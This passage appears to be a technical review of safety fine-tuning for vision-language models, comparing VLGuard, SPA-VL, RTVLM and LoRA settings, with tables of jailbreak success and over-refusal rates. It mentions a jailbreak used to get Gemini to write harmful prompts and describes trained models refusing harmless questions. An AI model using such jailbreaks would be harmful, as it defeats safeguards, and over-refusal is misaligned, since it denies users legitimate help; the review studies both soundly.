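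The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B when all the language model's weights were updated. Each figure is the percentage of requests the model answered, judged by checking its responses for refusal phrases.

| Test | Original | Post-hoc | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep (harmful) | 90.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VLGuard, harmful images | 72.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| VLGuard, harmful questions about harmless images | 87.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
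| XSTest, unsafe questions | 26.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| XSTest, safe questions | 91.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |

The FigStep rate also fell from 88.8% to 0 after training when measured with the classifier Llama-Guard, so the fall is not an artefact of phrase matching. General scores stayed about level. ScienceQA went from 67.7% to 68.5% with mixed fine-tuning, and VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs, went from 55.2% to 56.8%.

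Post-hoc fine-tuning took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs, whereas mixed fine-tuning repeats a whole training stage and needs all the original data. Mixed fine-tuning may resist attacks better, however. Zong and colleagues tried an automated attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful text request until it works. The attack succeeded on 62% of requests to the original model, 34% after post-hoc training and 20% after mixed training. A persistent attacker can therefore still break a model fairly often even if it scores zero on FigStep.

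### A steady average can hide over-refusal

In the paper's most useful experiment, Zong and colleagues varied the ordinary data. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard alone, on VLGuard plus 5,000 examples from LLaVA's own training data, and on VLGuard plus 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a text-only instruction dataset.

| Training data | XSTest safe questions answered (%) | XSTest unsafe questions answered (%) | Vision-language average |
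|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 91.2 | 26.5 | 61.4 |
| VLGuard only | 41.6 | 0.0 | 61.6 |
| VLGuard + 5,000 LLaVA | 80.8 | 6.0 | 62.8 |
| VLGuard + 5,000 Alpaca | 81.1 | 8.5 | 61.5 |

Training on VLGuard alone cut the number of safe questions answered from 228 to 104 out of 250, but the vision-language average did not reflect this drop because it combines only ScienceQA and VizWiz. Questions about school science or everyday photographs seldom sound dangerous, so a model can refuse most questions that contain an alarming word and still do well on both tests. ScienceQA is also a weak test of LLaVA's vision, as shown above. A developer who reported only harm scores and this average would have missed the VLGuard-only model's refusals of safe questions.

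Adding ordinary data brought compliance back to about 81% but also led to a few more unsafe answers. The model trained on VLGuard and LLaVA data still answered more of the safe questions and fewer of the unsafe ones than Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, so the improvement was more than a change in caution.

Alpaca worked as well as LLaVA's data on this measure, which helps developers who cannot get a model's original training data. But XSTest has no images, so text-only ordinary data may not keep a model willing to answer harmless questions about pictures.

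Zong and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data from 100 to 2,000 samples while holding the ordinary data fixed. A small number was enough to stop the model answering plainly worded harmful requests. Larger amounts mainly helped against prompts that tell the model to begin with words of agreement. Research on text models has found similar patterns. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model trained on data containing about 5% refusals responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. In *DataRx* (2026), a larger share of safety data generally meant fewer successful attacks but more over-refusal. The effect varied by dataset. With Aegis, a few samples produced most of the improvement, and adding more sometimes made attacks more successful. It makes sense to start with a small amount of safety data and increase it only if harm tests show that more is needed.

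In another experiment, Zong and colleagues removed all the privacy examples from a 500-image sample of VLGuard, and a model trained on the rest still refused every harmful privacy image in the test set. They read this as generalisation to an unseen kind of harm. But the training and test images come from the same collections, so the result could also mean that the model learned to refuse most pictures that resemble VLGuard's harmful ones.

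### SPA-VL: preference pairs and fewer outright refusals

VLGuard gives the model one answer to copy for each request. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a much larger dataset, gives two answers and marks the better one. It has 100,788 samples, 93,258 of them for training, and covers 53 narrow types of harm.

The team searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, using six keywords for each type of harm. For each image, Gemini wrote an easy question, usually beginning with "what" or "how", and then turned it into a harder question and a provocative statement. Because Gemini normally avoids writing harmful text, the team used a jailbreak to get the harder versions. Twelve VLMs answered the questions. The team used a safety classifier to group the models by how safe they were, and drew two answers to each question from different groups. GPT-4V chose the better answer for harmlessness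 and helpfulness, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. People agreed with its choices 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the type of question.

Only about half the questions are unsafe, and the preferred answers often give cautious help instead of refusing. Because GPT-4V only had to pick the better of two answers, its choice could still be unsafe. The classifier flagged 11.7% of the preferred answers as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones. That may be tolerable in preference training (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning would train the model to imitate the unsafe answers too, so a developer should filter them out first.

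Preference training on SPA-VL took more than 1,000 pairs to make LLaVA-1.5-7B much safer on MM-SafetyBench. The original model had an attack success rate of 20.5%, which fell only to 18.8% with 1,000 pairs. The rate was 4.5% with 5,000 pairs, 2.5% with 10,000 and 0.6% with 30,000. It was 1.5% with 90,000, so the last 60,000 pairs brought no further gain on this test.

The source of the answers mattered as much as their number. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained four models on about 10,000 pairs each, then attacked them with harmful text requests that also told the model to begin its answer agreeably. The attack worked 65% of the time when both answers in each pair came from the three safest models, 61% when they came from the five least safe, and 6.5% when they came from all twelve. A model in training learns from good answers to imitate and bad ones to avoid, and neither the safest nor the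 least safe models supply many of both.

### Controlled comparisons on one model

VLGuard and SPA-VL differ in so many ways that their published results do not show which differences matter. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, who ran the comparison of eight remedies discussed earlier, did more controlled experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B and scored the results with their benchmark, MultiTrust-X. They first trained one model on VLGuard and another on 2,000 preferred answers from SPA-VL. Both runs used supervised fine-tuning, the same 5,000 ordinary examples and the same settings. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

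| Task | VLGuard | SPA-VL answers |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks that combine image and text | 99.6 | 57.5 |
| Resisting harmful requests typed into an image | 99.5 | 91.0 |
| Resisting text jailbreaks | 93.8 | 91.3 |
| Protecting private details visible in an image | 82.8 | 14.1 |
| Identifying risks in a picture | 67.3 | 76.8 |

The model trained on VLGuard did better wherever the right response was to refuse. It did worse at identifying risks, often beginning with "I'm sorry" when the user had only asked what was dangerous in the scene. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to VLGuard's larger share of refusals. That probably explains much of it, but the images and questions also differed, and the researchers do not mention removing SPA-VL's unsafe answers.

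They also compared supervised fine-tuning on SPA-VL's preferred answers with a released model trained by DPO on the pairs. On jailbreaks that combine image and text, the DPO model scored 77.9 and the supervised model scored 51.1. When asked for private details from earlier in a conversation, the DPO model refused every time, while the supervised model refused only 10% of the time. The two models had similar general scores. They came from separate training runs with different settings, so this is weaker evidence about the methods than a matched comparison.

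Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by training on 200, 1,000 and 5,000 of SPA-VL's preferred answers. More safety data improved resistance to jailbreaks but lowered the benchmark's truthfulness score, which covers perception, reasoning and resistance to misleading input.

They then kept VLGuard's safety data fixed and varied the ordinary data. In the table, "reasoning" covers common sense, comparison and spatial or temporal questions about images, and "visual confusion" covers deceptive pictures such as illusions.

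| Ordinary samples | Reasoning | Visual confusion | Resisting image-and-text jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 61.3 | 60.0 | 22.4 |
| 0 | 50.8 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 58.6 | 99.9 |
| 5,000 | 57.6 | 58.7 | 99.6 |
| 8,000 | 59.1 | 57.4 | 99.9 |
| 10,000 | 58.3 | 56.5 | 99.8 |
| 15,000 | 58.0 | 59.4 | 99.8 |

The first 2,000 ordinary samples recovered more than half of the loss in reasoning and barely reduced safety. Beyond 5,000 samples, the scores moved up and down by a point or two with no clear trend, which could easily be variation between training runs. None of the amounts tested brought the reasoning score back to 61.3.

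These results qualify the claim that training on VLGuard barely reduces general ability. Zong and colleagues saw no drop in their average score even with no ordinary data, whereas Zhang, Huang and colleagues saw reasoning scores fall by more than 10 points with the same safety data and base model. The most likely reason is that they used different tests. Part of the drop may also come from refusals rather than lost skill, which a developer can check by counting the refusals among the wrong answers. Adding harmless questions with ordinary answers should correct needless refusals, while lost skill may call for gentler training.

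### How to write the answers

The wording of the safe answers also affects the result. Zhang, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a chain of reasoning about the risks in each VLGuard example and placed it before the unchanged original answer. Trained on safety data alone, the model scored 55.0 for reasoning with these longer answers, against 50.8 with the original answers. Its jailbreak scores fell by about a point at most. Adding 2,000 ordinary samples to the original answers had helped slightly more, so written reasoning seems to supplement ordinary data rather than replace it.

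Using ordinary examples that also included reasoning worked better. With 10,000 of them, the model scored 54.5 on the benchmark's measure of basic perception and reasoning, about the same as the original model's 54.1. It scored 40.2 on misleading questions and pictures, still well below the original model's 48.4.

Shorter changes to the answers can help as well. VLGuard's refusals typically open with a stock apology and then explain the problem. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated these two parts in experiments on text models. They trained each model on 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones, changing only the form of the safe answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

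| Form of the safe answer | XSTest safe questions answered (%) | Harmful requests answered, AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reason | 39 | 2 / 2 |
| Refusal sentence only | 48 | 3 / 2 |
| Reason only | 71 | 2 / 6 |
| Reason only, naming the specific request | 80 | 4 / 5 |

A reason-only answer to a request for counterfeiting methods would explain that counterfeiting is illegal and what the penalties are, without saying "I can't help with that". Kim and Kim argue that this stock sentence encourages the model to react to alarming words. With reason-only answers, compliance with safe requests rises greatly, while safety falls by a few percentage points. The same happened with Mistral-7B, which went from answering 49% of safe questions to 83%, and from 0% of MaliciousInstruct's harmful requests to 8%.

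The experiment used no images, so the size of the effect in a VLM is uncertain. A developer who adopts this style also can no longer measure refusals by matching phrases, because the safe answers don't contain the stock refusal wording.

### Can text-only safety data replace images?

Text-only safety data is cheaper and easier to find than safety data with images. Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with an existing text-only safety set and kept the same 5,000 ordinary examples. LLaVA-1.5-7B stopped answering the plain harmful text requests in AdvBench, but it still answered 87% of FigStep's requests, 85% of VLGuard's harmful questions about harmless images and 57% of its questions about harmful images. With VLGuard, all three rates were below 1%.

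Hu and colleagues got a better result after training the same model on 2,000 harmful text questions with safe answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plus 1,000 harmless questions. The model then gave safe answers to 96.4% of SafeBench, which comes from the FigStep paper. This seems at first to contradict Zong and colleagues' 87% failure rate on FigStep.

The two tests probably differ in what the written prompt contains. In Zong and colleagues' version, the harmful instruction appears as text in the picture, and the written prompt only asks the model to fill in a numbered list. In the SafeBench examples that Hu and colleagues show, the written prompt repeats the harmful request, so a model can refuse without reading the picture. The training data and scoring also differed, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

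Hu and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. On the part of MM-SafetyBench where the harmful phrase is typed into the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B was safe 20% of the time before training, 62% after text-only training and 95% after training on VLGuard. On VLSBench, where only the picture reveals the danger, the figures were 6.6%, 14.0% and 21.3%. LLaVA's answers on VLSBench were still mostly unsafe after either kind of training, and VLGuard has few examples where only the picture reveals the danger. Qwen2-VL-7B's larger gain from text-only training, reported above, suggests that newer models may apply more of what they learn from text to pictures.

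Text-only data is a cheap way to cover harmful questions, but training the model to detect harmful content in an image requires image-text examples.

### A worked mix

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on a mix of three kinds of data, each for a different goal. The first was harmful requests with refusals. The second was harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, with answers from the original model that were kept only if they were correct and not refusals. The third was ordinary data for the skill they wanted to protect, marking objects with boxes. They report that removing either set of harmless data caused a failure, and that the kind of failure depended on which set was removed.

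When the model answered in text, its refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 78.0% to 92.9% on held-out examples of a kind seen in training, and from 45.7% to 79.9% on a robot-safety test unlike anything in the training data. Over-refusal rose from 0% to 2% on harmless requests similar to those in the mix, but from 15.3% to 24.7% on MOSSBench. Harmless look-alikes seem to prevent over-refusal mainly on the kinds of request they cover, so they need to be varied. Even so, the rise on MOSSBench is much smaller than the one Shayegani and colleagues cite for a related Qwen model trained on VLGuard, from 21% to 95%.

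A reasonable first mix for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters would have about 10,000 examples, with the amounts to be adjusted after testing.

| Part | Examples | Answer to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests about pictures | 2,000 | A specific reason for declining, with safe help where possible |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 2,000 | The original model's answer, checked |
| Questions about present and absent objects | 1,000 | A confirmation or a correction, in equal numbers |
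| Ordinary image tasks | 5,000 | The original training answer, or the model's own answer, checked |

**Harmful requests** make up 20% of the mix, the same share as in Kim and Kim's experiments and slightly less than in VLGuard's post-hoc training. Some examples should have the harm in the picture, some in the question, some in both, and some only in the combination of the two, because VLGuard's results provide little evidence about the last case. Text-only examples can supply some of the harmful questions.

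Some harmless examples should reuse pictures from the harmful part of the training set with questions that deserve an answer, which fills the gap in VLGuard. For example, a picture of a knife could appear once with a request for help in hurting someone and once with a question about sharpening it. Using the original model's answers preserves the style of its ordinary replies but also any hallucinations, so someone has to check the answers against the pictures.

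Questions about both present and absent objects address the model's habit of answering "Yes" to any question. Equal numbers of each matter because training only on corrections about absent objects could teach the model to deny things that are in the picture.

**Ordinary tasks.** In the MultiTrust-X experiments, most of the recovery in general ability came with the first 2,000 to 5,000 samples of ordinary data. These samples should include the skills and answer formats the developer most wants to keep, such as reading charts or choosing a lettered option.

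The developer should also remove any training picture that appears in the tests, and keep at least one collection of harmful pictures and one of harmless look-alikes entirely out of the training set.

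## Training a low-rank adapter on red-teaming data

Once the data are ready, the developer must choose which of the model's weights to change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the language model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes those weights and trains a small correction to some of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method for text models in *LoRA*, and it can run on a single GPU.

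### How the adapter works

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output Wx. LoRA replaces W with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The developer sets the rank, r, much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B.

In a 7-billion-parameter language model such as Vicuna, many of the matrices are 4,096 by 4,096. With r = 8, A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to eight, and B expands them back to 4,096. Any correction the adapter makes passes through those eight numbers, so it can move the output in at most eight independent directions. Hu, Shen and colleagues hypothesised that fine-tuning needs only a few such directions.

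A starts with small random numbers and B starts with zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins.

The factor α/r scales the correction. With α = 32, it is 4 at rank 8 and 2 at rank 16. In experiments on text models in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), dividing by r made the best learning rate almost independent of the rank, so developers can usually keep the same rate when they change the rank. Changing α has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate, as Hu, Shen and colleagues point out, so there is little reason to tune both.

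After training, the developer can compute W + (α/r)BA once and store the result as an ordinary weight matrix. The merged model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed. Newer variants such as *BaLoRA* (2026) build on the same zero initialization and merging step. The developer can instead keep the adapter as a separate file, which makes it easy to compare the model with and without the training. But anyone who receives a safety adapter as a separate file can run the model without it.

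### What the small size saves

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, A and B at rank 8 each hold 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers. Together they hold 65,536, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Developers often adapt only the query and value matrices, two of the four matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in the input. In a model with 32 layers, that makes 64 adapted matrices and 4.2 million trained numbers, about 0.06% of a 7-billion-parameter model.

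A low-rank adapter mainly saves memory. Adam, the usual optimiser, needs a gradient and two running averages for every weight it trains. At four bytes each, these take 84 GB for a full model of 7 billion weights and 50 MB for an adapter of 4.2 million. The GPU still has to hold the frozen weights and intermediate results, but the total can fit on one 80 GB card.

LoRA reduces the computation needed for training by only about a third. For an N by N weight matrix W, full fine-tuning needs about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers, and N² to work out how W should change. LoRA skips the last step but adds 6Nr multiplications for its two smaller matrices, A and B, where r is their rank. With N = 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

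### The RTVLM experiment

In *Red Teaming Visual Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to train LLaVA on their red-teaming dataset, RTVLM. They reported fewer hallucinations, better answers to red-team questions and no noticeable loss of general ability. The first version of the paper, from January 2024, describes a dataset of 5,200 items in four categories.

| Category | Items | Example |
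|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1,800 | A question about Ed Sheeran's citizenship, shown with an American flag |
| Privacy | 400 | A personal question about someone in a photo |
| Safety | 1,000 | A jailbreak prompt typed into an image |
| Fairness | 2,000 | A request to write a short CV for a computer-generated face |

People wrote some of the questions, and GPT-4 wrote others from human-written examples. The team removed generated questions that were too similar to existing ones and checked the rest by hand. Each item is labeled as safe to answer, to be answered with caution, or to be refused.

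The team trained on 400 items from each category, 1,600 in all, with GPT-4V's answers as the targets. They applied LoRA to the query and value matrices and trained for three epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5, which took about half an hour on one A100 GPU. They did this twice, once from LLaVA-v1.5-7B and once from a version of that model already trained on ShareGPT4V, a set of images with detailed GPT-4V annotations.

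| Model | MMHal-Bench (0–6) | RTVLM test (0–10) | MMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 2.30 | 6.27 | 64.3 |
| After RTVLM training | 2.55 | 6.88 | 66.8 |
| ShareGPT4V version | 2.28 | 6.25 | 71.9 |
| After RTVLM training | 2.59 | 6.81 | 71.2 |

The abstract reports that LLaVA-v1.5 gained 10% on the RTVLM test and 13% on MMHal-Bench. The plain model gained 9.7% and 10.9%, and the ShareGPT4V version gained 9.0% and 13.6%, so the abstract seems to use the higher figure for each test. The discrepancy is small, but 13% overstates the plain model's gain on MMHal-Bench.

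### How strong the evidence is

Both models improved by similar amounts on both tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Another team made MMHal-Bench, so the benefit extended beyond questions in RTVLM's style.

The hallucination gain is still small for such a short test. A rise of 0.25 across MMHal-Bench's 96 questions is 24 points in total, and eight answers going from 0 to 3 could produce it. Li, Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the change in score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across questions, the 95% interval would run from just below zero to about 0.56.

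The only measure of harm is the 100-item RTVLM test. The team kept these items out of the training data, but they came from the same collection, so, as with VLGuard's test set, a better score may partly reflect familiarity with the style of the data. The paper also gives only the trained models' total scores, so the gain could come mostly from misleading questions about flags and hardly at all from dangerous requests. A test such as FigStep or MM-SafetyBench would have helped to settle this.

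GPT-4V was the teacher and also judged the answers on everything except fairness. Under its scoring guide, an answer to a safety item gets 5 or 6 if it has no obvious problem but shows no clear awareness of the risk, and 9 or 10 if it is free of problems and also warns about the risk. A model that learned to add GPT-4V's usual warnings could therefore gain several points on an answer that was already harmless. On items about private individuals, a refusal gets 7 or 8, and a refusal with reasons gets more.

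Li, Li and colleagues checked the judge against people, which many papers omit. Two annotators scored eight models' answers to the 100 test items. The team counted two scores as agreeing if both fell between 1 and 5 or both between 6 and 10, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-4V was clearly the better choice of judge, since its kappa with people was between 0.81 and 0.95, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 for GPT-4, which could not see the images.

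This check supports the judge's broad verdicts more than a difference of 0.6 points, because an answer's score can rise from 6 to 10 without leaving the upper half of the scale. The average scores agreed less well. People gave LLaVA-v1.5-7B 7.35 and GPT-4V gave it 6.27, a gap larger than the gain from training. People also rated the 7B model above the 13B model, while GPT-4V did the opposite. None of the eight models was trained on RTVLM, so the check can't show whether GPT-4V favoured answers that imitated its own.

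Li, Li and colleagues did not measure over-refusal either, and there is some reason to expect it from their data. They asked for descriptions of pictures of crowds connected with politics or race, and labelled each item for refusal or caution depending on how sensitive the picture was. In one of their examples, GPT-4V declines to say what happened in an image because it can't make assumptions about people. A model that learned to do this might refuse to describe a news photograph, and MMBench's multiple-choice questions would probably not reveal the problem.

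The MMBench results suggest that training did not cause a large loss of general ability. If the team used all 2,974 questions and about 10% of answers changed, the 95% interval for the ShareGPT4V version would run from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.5. That would rule out a loss of more than 2 points, but not a loss of more than 1. The plain model's gain of 2.5 points is harder to explain, since the RTVLM data doesn't cover the skills MMBench tests. It may come from a change in how the model formats its answers.

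### Differences between the two versions of the paper

The version published at the ACL conference in August 2024 describes a dataset almost twice as large, but its fine-tuning results are identical.

| | January 2024 | ACL, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total items | 5,200 | 10,200 |
| Privacy items | 400 | 1,000 |
| Safety items | 1,000 | 5,000, including new hate and crime questions |
| Training items | 400 per category | 400 per category |
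| Warm-up | 1,000 steps | Not mentioned |
| Gain on MMHal-Bench in the abstract | 13% | 13% |

The January version had only 400 privacy items, so using 400 for training would have left none for the 100-item test, which did not overlap with the training set. The larger dataset has enough for both. But the scores are identical in the two versions, so the team probably did not repeat the training, and the published results probably come from the smaller dataset. In that case, neither the training set nor the 100-item test included the new hate and crime questions.

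The 1,000-step warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero to its full value, is also puzzling because it may be longer than the whole run. Three passes through 1,600 items make 4,800 examples, which take 960 steps with a batch size of five and 300 steps with a batch size of 16. In a 300-step run, a learning rate that rose in a straight line would reach only 30% of its full value and average about 15%. The ACL version leaves out the warm-up and states no batch size, so it is unclear which schedule produced the results.

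Even without warm-up, 1e-5 is a low learning rate for LoRA. Zong and colleagues used 1e-5 for full fine-tuning of the same LLaVA model on VLGuard, but 2e-4, twenty times that rate, for LoRA. In Thinking Machines' experiments, the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in runs shorter than about 100 steps. Short runs need a higher rate because B starts at zero, and changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown. Thinking Machines' *lora primer* lists using the full fine-tuning rate for LoRA as a common mistake.

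RTVLM's adapter may therefore have changed the model only slightly, which would help explain why its MMBench score hardly fell. A large α could have made up for the low learning rate, but the paper reports neither α nor the rank. The experiment is better evidence that small updates do little damage to general ability than that LoRA usually preserves it.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Zong and colleagues found signs that training a small adapter is more likely than full fine-tuning to disturb a model's existing safety training. Their test of LLaVA-v1.5 with and without the flagged harmful training samples, described earlier, also included models whose visual instruction tuning used LoRA. The table gives the percentage of harmful text requests each model answered.

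| Model and data | AdvBench, full | AdvBench, LoRA | XSTest unsafe, full | XSTest unsafe, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original data | 6.5 | 10.6 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| 7B, cleaned data | 5.8 | 6.0 | 22.5 | 21.5 |
| 13B, original data | 2.1 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 14.5 |
| 13B, cleaned data | 1.7 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

With the original data, LoRA was less safe in all four comparisons, but cleaning the data removed most or all of the difference in three of them. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, including harmful ones. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because a 4.5-point gap on XSTest amounts to nine questions and the paper reports only one run of each kind. Still, the results suggest that a developer who uses LoRA has to check the training data as carefully as one who updates every weight. The harmful adapter that Gulati and Raval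 trained, described earlier, also supports this conclusion.

LoRA and full fine-tuning performed about equally in safety training on VLGuard. After post-hoc fine-tuning of the 7B model, LoRA matched full fine-tuning's near-zero rates of harmful answers on FigStep and VLGuard. The LoRA version answered 77.2% of XSTest's safe questions, and the fully tuned version answered 80.8%. For the 13B model, LoRA had the higher rate, at 83.2% compared with 77.2%. Neither method was consistently more prone to over-refusal, so computing requirements are a reasonable basis for choosing between them.

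### Does LoRA forget less?

The number of weights LoRA trains doesn't determine how much the model's behaviour changes. The adapter's correction is added to the whole output of a matrix, so a large correction in a few directions can affect every answer. Many developers nevertheless expect LoRA to preserve more of a model's earlier abilities because it changes fewer weights. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 paper on text models, expresses the same idea in its title.

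Zong and colleagues' results include a direct comparison on MMLU, a text-only test of knowledge in many subjects. These are the percentages correct before and after visual instruction tuning:

| Size | Vicuna, before tuning | LLaVA, full | LLaVA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 48.6 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| 13B | 54.5 | 44.7 | 43.5 |

Models trained with LoRA lost 11 points at both sizes, while fully fine-tuned models lost 12 and 10. Some of the loss may come from how the models formatted their answers, but there is no sign that LoRA reduced the loss.

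The much shorter safety training did little harm to general ability with either method. The 13B LLaVA scored 44.7% on MMLU before training on VLGuard, 44.8% after full fine-tuning and 46.1% after LoRA. Its ScienceQA scores were 71.6%, 70.8% and 70.9%, respectively. For small safety datasets, the amount of training and the choice of data probably affect forgetting more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

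LoRA and full fine-tuning can also produce different models even when their scores are similar. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, broke each weight matrix down into its main directions and their strengths, and found very different structures after the two kinds of training. Two models with similar scores on a benchmark could therefore behave differently on questions outside it, so a developer who switches methods should repeat all the tests.

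### Which layers to adapt

RTVLM adapts the query and value matrices, following the original LoRA paper. Hu, Shen and colleagues fixed the number of trainable parameters for GPT-3 at 18 million and compared ways to allocate them. Adapting more types of matrix at a low rank worked better than adapting one type at a higher rank. On WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries, accuracy was 70.4% with the query matrices alone at rank 8 and 73.7% with the query and value matrices at rank 4.

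However, they compared only attention matrices with one another. They froze the other main part of each layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately and contains most of the weights, and left it for later research. Thinking Machines compared attention and MLP adapters on Llama and Qwen text models and found that adapting only the attention matrices worked clearly worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter with 250 million weights did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million, so adapter size doesn't explain the difference. Adding attention matrices to the MLP adapter didn't improve results further.

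These experiments measured how well models learned to predict the text of instruction and reasoning datasets. Refusing harmful requests may be simple enough to learn through the attention matrices alone, and RTVLM's gains are consistent with that. Still, adapting every matrix in a language model the size of Vicuna-7B at rank 8 means training only 20 million parameters, about 0.3% of the total.

Researchers disagree on whether LoRA fully matches full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that it does on small and medium-sized datasets, if the adapter covers all layers and has a suitable learning rate. Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues report in *LoFT* (2026) that standard LoRA can still be less accurate and often takes longer to train. Their variant changes how the optimiser keeps its running averages so that each update is closer to a full fine-tuning update, and they found that this narrows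 the gap substantially. Different training settings may explain some of the disagreement, since too low a learning rate would also make LoRA look slow.

### How high the rank should be

The rank limits how much an adapter can store, but safety datasets are usually too small to reach that limit. Thinking Machines cites rough estimates from research on language models that a network can store about 2 bits per trained parameter and that memorising a typical dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token.

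A mix of 10,000 examples with answers of about 100 tokens each has about 1 million answer tokens, or at most about 1 million bits. A rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices has 4.2 million parameters and could hold about 8.4 million bits, which is enough for these answers. If every answer also included 1,000 tokens of written reasoning, the dataset would contain up to 11 million bits and could exceed that capacity. A developer could then raise the rank or adapt more matrices. This estimate is cautious because it assumes the adapter must memorise every word, while a useful model has to learn the pattern in the answers.

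In experiments, a low rank is often enough. In Hu, Shen and colleagues' tests on GPT-3, rank 1 on the query and value matrices scored 73.4% on WikiSQL and rank 64 scored 73.5%. They warned that a low rank would not suit every task, such as adapting a model to a language it had not been trained on. Baseten (2025), a company that sells AI infrastructure, tested LoRA on writing clinical notes, with answers of about 1,000 tokens. Ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 and above kept up. This is one task tested by a vendor, but the result fits the capacity estimate and makes rank 8 or 16 a sensible starting point.

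### Adapting the image encoder

All the adapters so far change the language model, but in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) adapted the image encoder. They had found that adding slight random noise to a picture made several VLMs less accurate and more likely to produce toxic text. For InternVL2-8B, the share of toxic replies rose from 50.5% to 57.2%.

The Robust-VLGuard dataset has 2,000 safety examples and 4,467 ordinary ones. Half the safety examples come from VLGuard and half from a text-only safety set. Its developers paired 500 of the text-only examples with random, unrelated photographs. During training, they added noise to 70% of the images. For LLaVA and InternVL2, they trained only a rank-16 adapter on the image encoder. For MiniGPT-4, they also trained the projector, which helped that model but made the other two overfit.

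The table shows results with clean images. The toxicity score is the share of replies that a classifier rated as toxic when the model was given RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text prompts that tend to draw out offensive language.

| Model | Training data | MM-Vet (%) | Toxic replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | None | 59.9 | 50.5 |
| | VLGuard | 42.9 | 27.7 |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 56.2 | 29.9 |
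| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | None | 33.0 | 57.7 |
| | VLGuard | 28.8 | 50.3 |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 30.3 | 43.6 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | None | 26.7 | 34.8 |
| | VLGuard | 17.5 | 41.3 |
| | Robust-VLGuard | 26.9 | 16.0 |

Training on Robust-VLGuard reduced toxic replies for all three models and lowered their MM-Vet scores by at most 3.7 points. InternVL2 lost 17 points after training on VLGuard (the paper misprints this as 7.0), which shows that safety training can seriously damage a model stronger than LLaVA. VLGuard's ordinary data came from LLaVA's training set, which may have suited InternVL2 poorly.

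The results don't show that an adapter works better in the encoder than in the language model. The two datasets differ in their ordinary examples, their safety examples and the use of noise, and any of these could explain the gap. A fair test would train the encoder and the language model separately on the same data. MM-Vet's small size also makes each score uncertain by several points.

The structure of a VLM suggests limits to the approach. In a model like LLaVA, the encoder processes the picture without access to the question, so a picture of a knife produces the same features whether the question about it is harmless or harmful. An encoder adapter can make danger easier to detect from those features, but whether the model refuses still depends on the frozen language model. The adapter also has no effect when the user sends only text, so the model keeps all its text abilities but remains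 just as vulnerable to harmful text requests. For the same reason, the 500 safety examples without pictures could not have taught an encoder-only adapter anything.

Reducing hallucination is a better reason to train the encoder, because an adapter there might recover details that a frozen encoder drops. Wang, Zuo and colleagues did not run a dedicated hallucination test, so their work provides little evidence on whether this happens.

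### Choosing the settings

The three training runs on LLaVA-v1.5-7B used very different settings.

| | RTVLM | VLGuard with LoRA | Robust-VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part adapted | Query and value matrices | Language model | Image encoder |
| Examples | 1,600 | About 8,000 | 6,467 |
| Epochs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 1e-5 | 2e-4 | 4e-5 |
| Batch size | Not stated | 128 | 16 |
| Training steps | Unknown | About 190 | About 1,200 |

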